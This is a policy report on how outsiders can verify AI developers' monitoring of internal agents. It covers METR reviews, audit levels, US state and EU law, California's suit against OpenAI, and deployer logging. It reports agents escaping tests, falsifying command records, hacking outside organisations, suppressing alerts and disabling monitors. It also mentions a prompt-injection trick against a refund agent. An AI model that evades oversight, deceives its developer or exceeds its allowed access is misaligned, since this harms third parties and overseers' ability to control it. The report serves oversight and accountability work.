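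Employee-like access solves some of these problems and may create others. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, notes that it raises questions about independent oversight. Reviewers who work beside a company's staff for months will understand its systems far better than a team that visits for six days. They may also come to like the staff and share their assumptions, which is one possible reason factory auditors reported fewer violations on return visits. Regularly replacing some reviewers would limit this while keeping some of the team's knowledge.

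### A verdict without most of the evidence

In November METR published a much deeper study of Anthropic. It examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, not how well the company monitored its agents, but its terms show what close access can and can't give the public. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, holding about fifteen interviews and examining internal data. They took no payment but again had free use of the company's models.

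METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by warning that METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

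Without that right, readers might have mistaken the published evidence for all the evidence. The disclosure lets them see how much they are taking on trust, but they still can't examine what is missing. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

METR also used its access to check a public claim by Anthropic. The August risk report said that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall factor above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

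METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public report was accurate but left out what an outsider would have needed to work this out. A reviewer who compares public claims with private documents can find this kind of problem without revealing technical secrets. Claims about monitoring would be worth checking in the same way, since a sentence such as "we monitor most internal agents" may also have had its qualifications removed before publication.

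### A trust that could ask and a model that answered

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, can now require an outside review of the risk reports. The Next Web and thezvi both noted in August that it had not done so for that month's report, and thezvi thought it should at least do so for the next one. METR reviewed two sections of the report in the fall, but the terms let Anthropic redact what METR wrote and, in one case, veto it.

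A review that the Trust ordered could be more independent if the Trust also chose the reviewer and received the full text before the company's managers could edit it. This would come closer to the random assignment in Gujarat, because the managers under review would not pick their own reviewer. The Trust is still part of Anthropic's structure, so outsiders would need to know how it chose the reviewer.

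Anthropic used its own model for another review. The Next Web reports that Claude read the incident that the company had redacted from the August report and gave a judgment on it. This approach is appealing because a model can read a long confidential file in minutes, and the company doesn't have to show its secrets to another organization.

Claude's review is not an outside review, because Anthropic trained Claude and outsiders can't repeat the exercise without the file. Claude may also share the blind spots of the Claude agents it assesses. METR suspected the same problem with Sol at OpenAI, but it at least wrote its own instructions for Sol and tried to check the answers by hand. A model-written review would be worth more if an outsider chose the instructions, tested models from several developers on incidents with known flaws, and then ran them all on the same file. Until then, it is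 better to treat Claude's verdict as a statement by the company.

### Publishing the details or showing them in confidence

Some monitoring details need to be kept from attackers and from later models that might learn from them. Anthropic also withholds some safety information, such as details of computing and training, because it is commercially sensitive.

The commercial reason for redaction is weaker for monitoring than for research methods. A developer could not train a stronger model by learning that a competitor's monitor catches 48% of planted violations. The figure might embarrass the company that published it, but that is a poor reason to redact it. A reviewer who has seen the full text can help by stating whether each redaction protects against misuse, protects a trade secret, or does neither.

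Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators at OpenAI, has argued in a personal capacity for publishing more. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she writes that the science of how AI might escape human control is still young, and that companies do not make standardized claims that an auditor could cleanly verify. She worries that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgment. METR's November assessment supports her point, since readers can't debate what the ambiguous evidence means without seeing it.

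Confidential access works better when the question has a definite answer. Two competent reviewers with the same records should agree on whether a monitor read a certain set of runs and how many planted violations reached a person, so a reader loses little by not seeing the records. Most of what outsiders need to know about monitoring is factual in this way. Cotra's case for open evidence is much stronger when the question is whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because that is a matter of judgment.

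The reviewer also becomes a target for attackers. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March 2026 and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had accidentally exposed. The attempt failed, and METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident. A reviewer that kept a list of weaknesses in several developers' monitoring would be a more tempting target than any one of those developers.

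METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest end, only the researchers directly involved know about a non-public model, and they refer to it by a codename. Brundage and colleagues add precautions from other industries, such as having auditors work on the company's premises or on devices the company monitors. These measures protect secrets but let the company see what the auditors are looking at, so for tests Brundage and colleagues want secure environments where the company can neither watch nor influence the auditor. Such environments would also help keep tests with planted violations blind.

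A company may still refuse to show auditors something. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an unfavorable conclusion if the company has no adequate reason for refusing, as financial auditors already do. This gives the company an incentive to disclose without forcing it to.

### Four levels of assurance

News reports can call both a reading of one document and an eleven-week stay "independent" reviews. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels to show how much confidence a review deserves. Many people co-wrote the proposal, including staff of METR and other organizations that assess AI and have an interest in more auditing, but it openly describes what each level would miss.

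| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor gets | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–600,000 | Access to the model and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
| 2. Moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Samples of logs, records of decisions and past incidents, and interviews across the company | Problems outside the samples, and sophisticated fraud |
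| 3. High | Several years, several million dollars a year | Authority to examine any system or decision | Deception that compromises the auditors' own tools |
| 4. Very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections and several separate audit teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The cost figures are loose estimates. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. In January 2026 they thought level 2 could be ready by the middle of the year. Level 3 might follow in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, but only with heavy investment.

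None of METR's reviews exactly matches a level in the table. The six-day review at OpenAI was shorter than a typical level 1 audit, although the raw transcripts and staff interviews went beyond what that level requires. The November study of Anthropic had the length and access of level 2 but covered a subject other than monitoring. The October review of the misalignment section relied entirely on the company's own report, which puts it below level 1.

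A level 1 audit of monitoring would add little to what Anthropic and OpenAI have already published, because the auditor would still take most of the company's statements at face value. A level 2 audit would add much more, because the auditor could compare the coverage figures with samples of the logs, rerun some of the company's tests of its monitor and trace old alerts to the people who decided how to respond. Brundage and colleagues expect audits at this level to detect negligence, selective reporting and gaps between policy and practice. Most of the monitoring failures that developers disclosed in 2026 looked like mistakes, such as the setting that disabled filters for Anthropic's contractors, so a level 2 audit would have had a fair chance of finding several of them.

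Levels 3 and 4 are for outsiders who think a company might lie. At level 3, someone other than the audited company must fund the audit, and an oversight body receives the unredacted reports and can inspect the audit. At level 4, the logs must be hard to alter without leaving a trace. Few customers need that much assurance today, but a government might need it before relying on a rival country's promise to limit its AI.

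Brundage and colleagues also propose a partial substitute for Gujarat's back-checks: a body to oversee the auditors, modeled on the one the United States created for financial auditors after the Enron accounting scandal. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation for poor work. It could also send a second team to re-examine a random fifth of the alerts that the first team had accepted as false alarms, which would give the first team a reason to be careful that didn't depend on the company's goodwill.

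## What AI law requires of monitoring and how it is enforced

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws on the most capable AI models. These laws mostly govern what a developer documents and reports, so a company can meet many of the requirements without monitoring its agents well. Before 2028, no American state will require developers to admit an independent auditor, and METR needed an invitation for each of its reviews.

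### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires these large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that states how they assess and limit severe risks. The framework must describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

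The act therefore covers models that the company never releases. But it doesn't specify what share of transcripts a monitor must read, how many violations it must catch or how quickly staff must respond. The act defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, so a framework can ignore agents that delete other people's work.

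Developers send summaries of internal risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These summaries are exempt from public records requests, and the act gives the office no power to inspect the company or the records behind them. A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or about following the framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties.

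Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. Most types of reportable incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe, but one covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to produce it and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The Hugging Face break-in is a hard case under this definition. It killed nobody, and there is no sign that the damage came near $1 billion. But some agents falsified the record of their commands during a test of hacking, not of deceiving OpenAI. The company could still argue that the episode didn't materially raise the risk of a catastrophe, and an official would need the transcripts to judge that claim.

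SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of such incidents. They can report a serious danger or a violation of the act to the attorney general, federal authorities or a manager with the power to investigate. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who reports through it, and share the reports with directors at least once a quarter.

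An engineer on a product team who happens to see an agent on the internet may fall outside this group. California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer for reporting a violation of the act, but an alarming event is not always a violation.

Lawmakers weakened the bill before passing it. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower rules and limited some types of incident to those that cause actual harm. An earlier Assembly analysis describes a draft that required annual third-party audits from 2030, but the final act does not require them.

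### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments the following March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments brought it close to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that both laws use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, but New York's applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. A developer could therefore dispute whether the act covers an internal model trained and run entirely outside the state.

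New York requires incident reports within 72 hours instead of 15 days. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version dropped third-party audits and whistleblower protections. Each report must state whether the incident involved internal use of a model, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The legislature originally passed maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. JD Supra reported that the state planned to reduce these to $1 million and $3 million.

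The most promising difference is a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The law firm Davis Polk says the office will enforce parts of the act alongside the attorney general. Charges on large developers will help pay for it. Short and Toffel's research on polluters suggests that companies keep their promises better when a regulator is watching, and an office with its own budget can watch more closely than one that only receives reports.

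Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, a check that California and New York dropped. An auditor who only confirms that a company follows its own framework could pass a company whose framework promises very little. Who chooses and pays the auditor will also matter. In Gujarat, factories that hired their own auditors could buy favorable reports.

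### The EU's duties and the research exemption

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, report serious incidents without undue delay and keep their models secure. The European Commission counts loss of control among the systemic risks.

A voluntary Code of Practice gives companies one way to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) lists some of their commitments, including reassessing risks after serious incidents and adding safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. Signatories must submit a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. Meta declined to sign in 2025, but the AI Act still applies to it.

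The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine a company up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The same maximum fine applies to a company that gives misleading answers to a formal request for information. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum is €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The unit that evaluates models has only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), so it can't look closely at many companies at once.

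Lawyers disagree about whether any of these requirements cover a model that the developer has never released. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model is "placed on the market", which roughly means made available in the EU for the first time. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* argues that the duty to report incidents begins only at that point. OpenAI has said that an internal research model it never released was the main driver of the breach. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares that the act is product legislation, built around the moment a product reaches the market. On this reading, a developer could use its most dangerous model internally for years without having to report incidents to the EU.

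The Commission reads the act differently. It told Soares that the duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Article 55 gives this reading some support, because it covers risks that arise from a model's development as well as from its release. The Commission's 2025 guidelines also treat everything a developer builds from one large pre-training run as the same model, so an unreleased version of a public model may already be covered. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the Hugging Face attack. If Sol was on the EU market by then, the duty to report could apply through Sol even if the research model was exempt.

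According to a recital, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the act, a developer's own model is not covered if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights. This implies that the act might cover a model that writes much of the code for a public product, even if no customer can use the model directly.

The Commission's reading fits the purpose of the law better, because a company cannot manage the risks of developing a model if it starts only after release. The reading is most convincing for a model that the company later sells, because the company has to show that it managed the risks during development. For a research model that never leaves the company, the exemption is a serious obstacle to this reading, and a court could well side with the developer.

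Even if the duties do apply, the EU's strongest remedy is to take a model off the market, which achieves nothing when an internal model was never on it. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that companies can also say they have shut down one model and moved to another. He suggested that regulators could instead require specific safeguards, such as restricting a model's internet access until the company fixes a safety problem.

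### Which duties a paper program could meet

A company can meet some of these duties by publishing a document and others by doing what the document promises. Very few require the company to succeed in preventing harm.

| Duty | Where it applies | What meets it | Could a paper program meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework that covers internal use | California | A document | Yes |
| Send summaries of internal risk assessments | California | A document | Yes |
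| Comply with the framework | California | Following the document | Yes, if the framework promises little |
| Make no false statements about risk | California | Accurate statements | Yes, if the statements are vague |
| Report serious incidents on time | California, New York, EU | Reporting what the company discovers | Mostly, because it discovers little |
| Pass an independent audit | Illinois, from 2028 | An auditor's approval | Depends on what the auditor tests |
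| Mitigate systemic risks | EU | Partly a result | Not if the regulator tests the safeguards |
| Avoid creating a public nuisance | California's general law | A result | No, if harm follows |

The duty to comply with a framework is stricter than the duty to publish one, because it makes specific promises enforceable. If a developer promises that a monitor will read every transcript from its internal agents, and the monitor reads only 5% of them, the attorney general can sue. A developer that promises only "appropriate monitoring" faces much less legal risk. Developers can also lower their own standards, as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Responsible Care had a similar weakness, because each chemical company set its own targets.

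The duty in the last row comes from a much older area of law that isn't specific to AI. It is the only duty in the table that depends entirely on what happens to other people, and California used it in its case against OpenAI.

### A dispute over OpenAI's own framework

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by not following its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI treated this coding model as having high cybersecurity capability. The group argued that the framework required safeguards against misalignment for such a model, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

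OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the framework required those safeguards only if a model combined high cyber capability with the ability to work autonomously for long periods, which it believed this model lacked. It acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating, and no public finding has settled whether OpenAI broke the law.

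A company that writes its own rules can benefit when they are unclear. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, but SB 53 doesn't tell them to treat frameworks that way. Still, the published framework gave the Midas Project a specific promise to compare with what OpenAI did. A framework can therefore help outsiders even when nobody pays a penalty, as long as it is specific enough for them to argue about whether the company followed it.

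### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. No court has ruled on the claims. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict control and constant oversight while it "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies.

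According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) also reports the allegation that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If both numbers are right, OpenAI disclosed at most a third of the incidents to the public. Some of the gap could come from different definitions, since a brief escape that affected nobody might be included in one count but not the other.

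The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. It claims the company answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the company's technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and new framework for tracking misaligned behavior, and said it would keep working with the attorney general, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Other developers have had similar incidents. In September, Google said a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a test. But incidents at other developers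 don't rebut the allegation that OpenAI misled people about its monitoring.

The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, not SB 53. SB 53 could still matter in the case, because the Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a breach of another statute can count as an unlawful practice. A clear advantage of the older laws for the state is that they don't require it to prove a catastrophic risk.

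The state is asking for $2,500 per violation under the Unfair Competition Law from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. It would need to prove 200 violations by each to reach $1 million, the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The larger threats are a court order to change how OpenAI tests its models and the loss of any profits from the alleged violations.

The claim about misleading statements matters most for monitoring. OpenAI might argue that general assurances of safety are puffery, as Goldman Sachs' lawyers did about the bank's statements on integrity. A court that accepted this would make vague claims legally safer than specific ones. OpenAI's statement that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic is far more useful to an outsider than a promise of robust monitoring, but it is also riskier to publish because it is much easier to check.

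Other states are gathering evidence. The Next Web reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and that 15 states had earlier told the company to preserve its documents.

### The EU's inquiries

The EU has moved more slowly. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organizations. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the office's first requests to developers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

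On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) says these could open in December or slip to January. As of December 6 the Commission said it had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies, so it had not accused either company of breaking the law or found that either had.

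Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could get around the research exemption by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. It might then not have to show that the escaped model was itself on the market. Timing may also complicate enforcement, because the attack on Hugging Face and the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July all happened before the AI Office could impose fines, though the duties had applied since August 2025.

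The Commission has been firmer about an earlier incident. According to Soares, it acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to file a report the AI Act required after its models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. No court has tested the Commission's reading of the law, but the episode suggests that the Commission will apply incident duties to models in testing, and that a company may fail to report even after signing the Code.

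### What it costs to find a failure

These laws do little to reward a company for finding its own failures. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, so a developer that doesn't look for incidents never has to report them. The act keeps reports out of public records, which makes reporting somewhat safer, but it lets the state share them with other agencies and doesn't reduce penalties for companies that come forward.

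Suppose an incident will cost a developer *L* in lawsuits and investigations if the authorities learn of it, plus a penalty *F* if the developer hid it. If the authorities have a probability *d* of discovering a hidden incident, hiding it costs *d* × (*L* + *F*) on average. Reporting is cheaper only if *d* is greater than *L*/(*L* + *F*).

If an incident would cost a company $20 million once the authorities knew about it (an invented figure), the chance of their finding out, *d*, would have to be about 95% for reporting to be cheaper than hiding it under California's SB 53, which has a maximum penalty of $1 million. With an EU-sized penalty of $300 million, *d* would have to be only about 6%. If *d* is 10%, a company in California expects to pay $20 million if it reports the incident, $2.1 million if it hides it, and $2 million if it never discovers it.

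The real incentives are probably better than this calculation suggests, since it leaves out that monitoring can prevent the next incident. SB 53's whistleblower rules also raise the chance of exposure, and a developer that has promised close monitoring in its framework breaks the law if it doesn't do it. But the promise only helps if it is specific, and the developer decides how specific to make it.

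In the EU, a company's commitments under the Code of Practice can lower its fine, because the Commission must take them into account when setting the amount. Lowering fines just for signing the Code would have the same flaw as the American discount for having a compliance program. It would be better to reserve the reduction for companies that kept their commitments and reported their own incidents.

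California's suit gives developers reasons both to disclose less and to disclose more. Boone notes that Bonta cited OpenAI's October disclosure that its internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a later OpenAI study that found more capable models are harder to supervise. Other companies may conclude that they should publish less. But one of the suit's main complaints is that OpenAI disclosed too few incidents, and a company that had disclosed all 80 would be better placed to answer it. Anthropic also disclosed its incidents and is not a defendant in this suit, perhaps because of its candor or because its agents did less damage.

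Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to require companies to publish agent traces, which show what engineers asked for and what the agents did. Outsiders could then look for failures, and developers would gain less by not looking for them. But the traces could reveal trade secrets and security flaws, and companies would have a reason to keep fewer records.

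## Companies that run agents they did not build

Laws on frontier AI mostly regulate the few companies that train the largest models. Far more companies are deployers, which buy an agent, connect it to their systems and let it work with their customers or staff. A deployer knows less about the model than the developer but can often see more of the consequences, because it owns the records that the agent reads and changes.

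### What a deployer can record

An agent affects a business through tools, such as a customer database, an email account or a payment service, and every use of a tool sends a request through ordinary software. A deployer that controls this software can log the request, the permission used, the data returned and any resulting change. This log doesn't depend on the supplier's cooperation or on the model's account of what it did.

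| Information | Can the deployer record it? |
|---|---|
| Messages and files given to the agent | Usually |
| Tool calls and the permissions they used | Yes, if the tools run on the deployer's own systems |
| Changes to the deployer's own records | Yes |
| The model's chain of thought | Sometimes in full, but often only a summary or nothing |
| The model's version and the supplier's hidden instructions | Only if the supplier reveals them |
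| Alerts from the supplier's own monitoring | Only if the supplier shares them |
| The calculations inside the model | No, unless the deployer runs the model itself |

A summary of the chain of thought can leave out the one sentence that would have revealed a problem. The supplier may also replace the model overnight, and the deployer may notice only that its agent has started to behave differently. One inexpensive defense is to give the agent the same 200 old requests every night, with its tools disconnected from real accounts, and compare its decisions from one night to the next. This can show that something has changed, but not what the supplier changed.

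### An agent that issues refunds

In this invented example, an online retailer's agent handles 10,000 refund requests a month. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken. The agent looks up the order, reads the returns policy, examines the customer's photo and requests a $60 refund from the payment service.

The log should contain the customer's messages and photo, the order, the version of the policy the agent read, the refund request and the payment service's reply. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* notes that current logs typically cover such events, but argues that many serious failures come from breakdowns in how people delegate to AI and oversee it. The retailer should therefore also log whether a person had to approve the refund, who approved it, what they saw and how long they took, because someone who approves 300 refunds at two seconds each isn't really checking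 them.

The payment service should enforce the limits itself. It could pay only to the card used for the purchase, never refund more than the customer paid, hold any refund above $200 until a person approves it, and stop after $20,000 in a day. The same rules would be weaker as instructions to the agent, because a customer might trick the agent into ignoring them, for example by hiding a fake message from a manager in the photo. Even if the agent is fooled, the payment service limits the retailer's loss to $20,000 a day.

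These limits protect the retailer's money, but they don't help a customer whose valid claim the agent refuses, because a refusal never reaches the payment service. A retailer that reviews only payments could miss these wrongful refusals even if its controls are strict.

If the agent refuses 3,000 requests a month, a person might read a random sample of 200 refusals. That sample can easily miss rare mistakes, so reviewers should also read the riskiest cases, such as refusals on expensive orders and repeated refunds just below $200.

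A customer can check only their own case, and to do so they need a reason for the decision and a way to reach a person. A regulator could check the retailer's log against the payment company's records for refunds missing from the log. The regulator's staff could also buy goods, request refunds that the retailer clearly owes, and count the refusals. This seeded test doesn't need the retailer's permission, so a newspaper or consumer group could run it too. Outsiders have no similar way to test agents that work only inside a developer.

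### What suppliers disclose about their agents

A company choosing an agent will find little public information about its safety. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for eight kinds of safety information, including guardrails, test results and outside testing, on each of 30 prominent agents as they stood on December 31, 2025. They found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. Enterprise agents, which businesses buy to automate their work, had the largest gaps, with 66% of entries empty, compared with 44% for chat agents.

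Suppliers of 25 of the agents disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and the researchers found no information about third-party testing for 23. Only four agents had a safety document about the agent itself rather than the underlying model. This matters to deployers because testing the model alone can miss risks created by the agent's tools and permissions.

The results on monitoring were also poor. Ten agents showed users detailed records of their actions with visible reasoning, and six showed only summarized reasoning. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a limit. For many enterprise agents, the researchers couldn't tell from public information whether a customer could monitor individual runs. They found no documented way to stop four agents that can act autonomously, and some enterprise platforms could only stop every agent at once. A retailer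 on such a platform might hesitate to halt a faulty refund agent because that would also shut down its delivery agent.

The index relies on public documents, and the researchers did not test the agents' behavior. An empty entry may mean that the supplier does the work but doesn't publish it, and large customers may learn more under a confidentiality agreement. The researchers gave suppliers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. Some suppliers may have disclosed more since the end of 2025. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) had found the same pattern earlier, with developers saying plenty about what their agents could do and much less about safety.

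### What an ISO certificate shows

Suppliers are more likely to advertise certificates than safety frameworks. Staufer and colleagues found no safety framework for ten of the 30 agents and no compliance standard for five. One standard they list, ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, describes how an organization should manage its AI systems.

The standard calls for an AI policy, assigned responsibilities, assessments of risks and effects on people, internal audits and regular management reviews. It also lists controls the organization should consider, including monitoring AI systems in use and keeping event logs. A certifier normally reads the documents first, then interviews staff and samples records to check that the organization follows its own procedures. The certifier returns for a shorter check each year and a full one every three years.

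If the retailer's procedure requires a reviewer to read 200 refusals a month, the certifier might ask for March's records and find 200 signed entries. Those entries show that the review took place, but not that the reviewer would recognize a wrongful refusal. The standard sets no minimum catch rate and doesn't require the certifier to plant a violation and see whether anyone finds it. A retailer whose reviewers miss 95% of wrongful refusals could therefore hold a valid certificate.

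The certificate still has some value. A company with no procedures or records should fail to get one, and the standard requires the company to make somebody responsible, which seemed to help in the research on diversity programs. Buyers should check its scope, because the company chooses which of its activities the certificate covers. A supplier's certificate also doesn't cover how the retailer has set up the agent, including whether the retailer set the $200 limit.

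### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 requires companies to audit software that most of them didn't build. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people in the city have had to commission an independent bias audit each year, post the results and notify applicants. The law doesn't ban a tool that performs badly in the audit.

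Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search for audits and notices from 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audits and 13 notices.

Nobody could tell whether this was mass disobedience, because employers judge for themselves whether the law covers them. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. The law firm Fisher Phillips explains that an employer can properly say it isn't covered as long as human managers play the predominant role. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

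Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law or was exempt. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit. If a tenth of the other 253 used a covered tool, about 36% of covered employers had complied. If six-tenths did, only about 8% had. (Both shares are invented, because nobody knows the real one.)

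The audits that employers did post looked suspiciously good. They reported impact ratios, which divide the rate at which a tool selects one group by the rate for the group it selects most often. A ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination, but only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8. In a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market fall below that threshold, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Posting a bad result could help someone sue the employer for discrimination, whereas withholding it risked a fine of at most $1,500 per violation per day. These employers faced the same compliance trap, but they had already run the test.

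Most employers lease their hiring tools, and neither they nor their auditors usually have access to the supplier's system and training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules leave many details to the auditor, including how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's system for enforcing the law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the responsible department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer supposedly breaking the law.

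The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. All 32 had published an audit, so the review left out employers that had posted nothing, where the most serious violations would be.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But it relied mainly on complaints, and an applicant who never receives a notice may not know to complain. It agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full, including better handling of complaints and closer reviews of audits. It declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding unreported violations.

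A law on monitoring agents could fail in the same way. If it covered only agents that make decisions on their own, a company could add an employee who approves everything and declare itself exempt. Requiring companies that claim an exemption to file a short explanation would at least give outsiders a list of companies to check.

### What the EU will require of deployers

The EU's AI Act places direct duties on companies that use "high-risk" AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires them to monitor the system according to the supplier's instructions and assign oversight to competent, trained people with real authority. If a company has reason to think the system poses a serious risk, it must stop using it and tell the supplier and the authorities. It must also report serious incidents immediately.

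Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". A deployer whose supplier holds all the logs may have little to keep. The supplier must build a system that can produce logs, including logs that help the deployer monitor it, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* sets out.

These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amendment in July postponed them. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, gives two new dates:

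| Type of high-risk system | Duties start |
|---|---|
| Systems used in listed sensitive areas, such as hiring, education and law enforcement | December 2, 2027 |
| Systems that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterward, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Suppliers often replace the models underlying their agents. If a new model counts as a significant change, most agents will soon lose the exemption. If it doesn't, a hiring agent sold in November 2027 could remain exempt for years.

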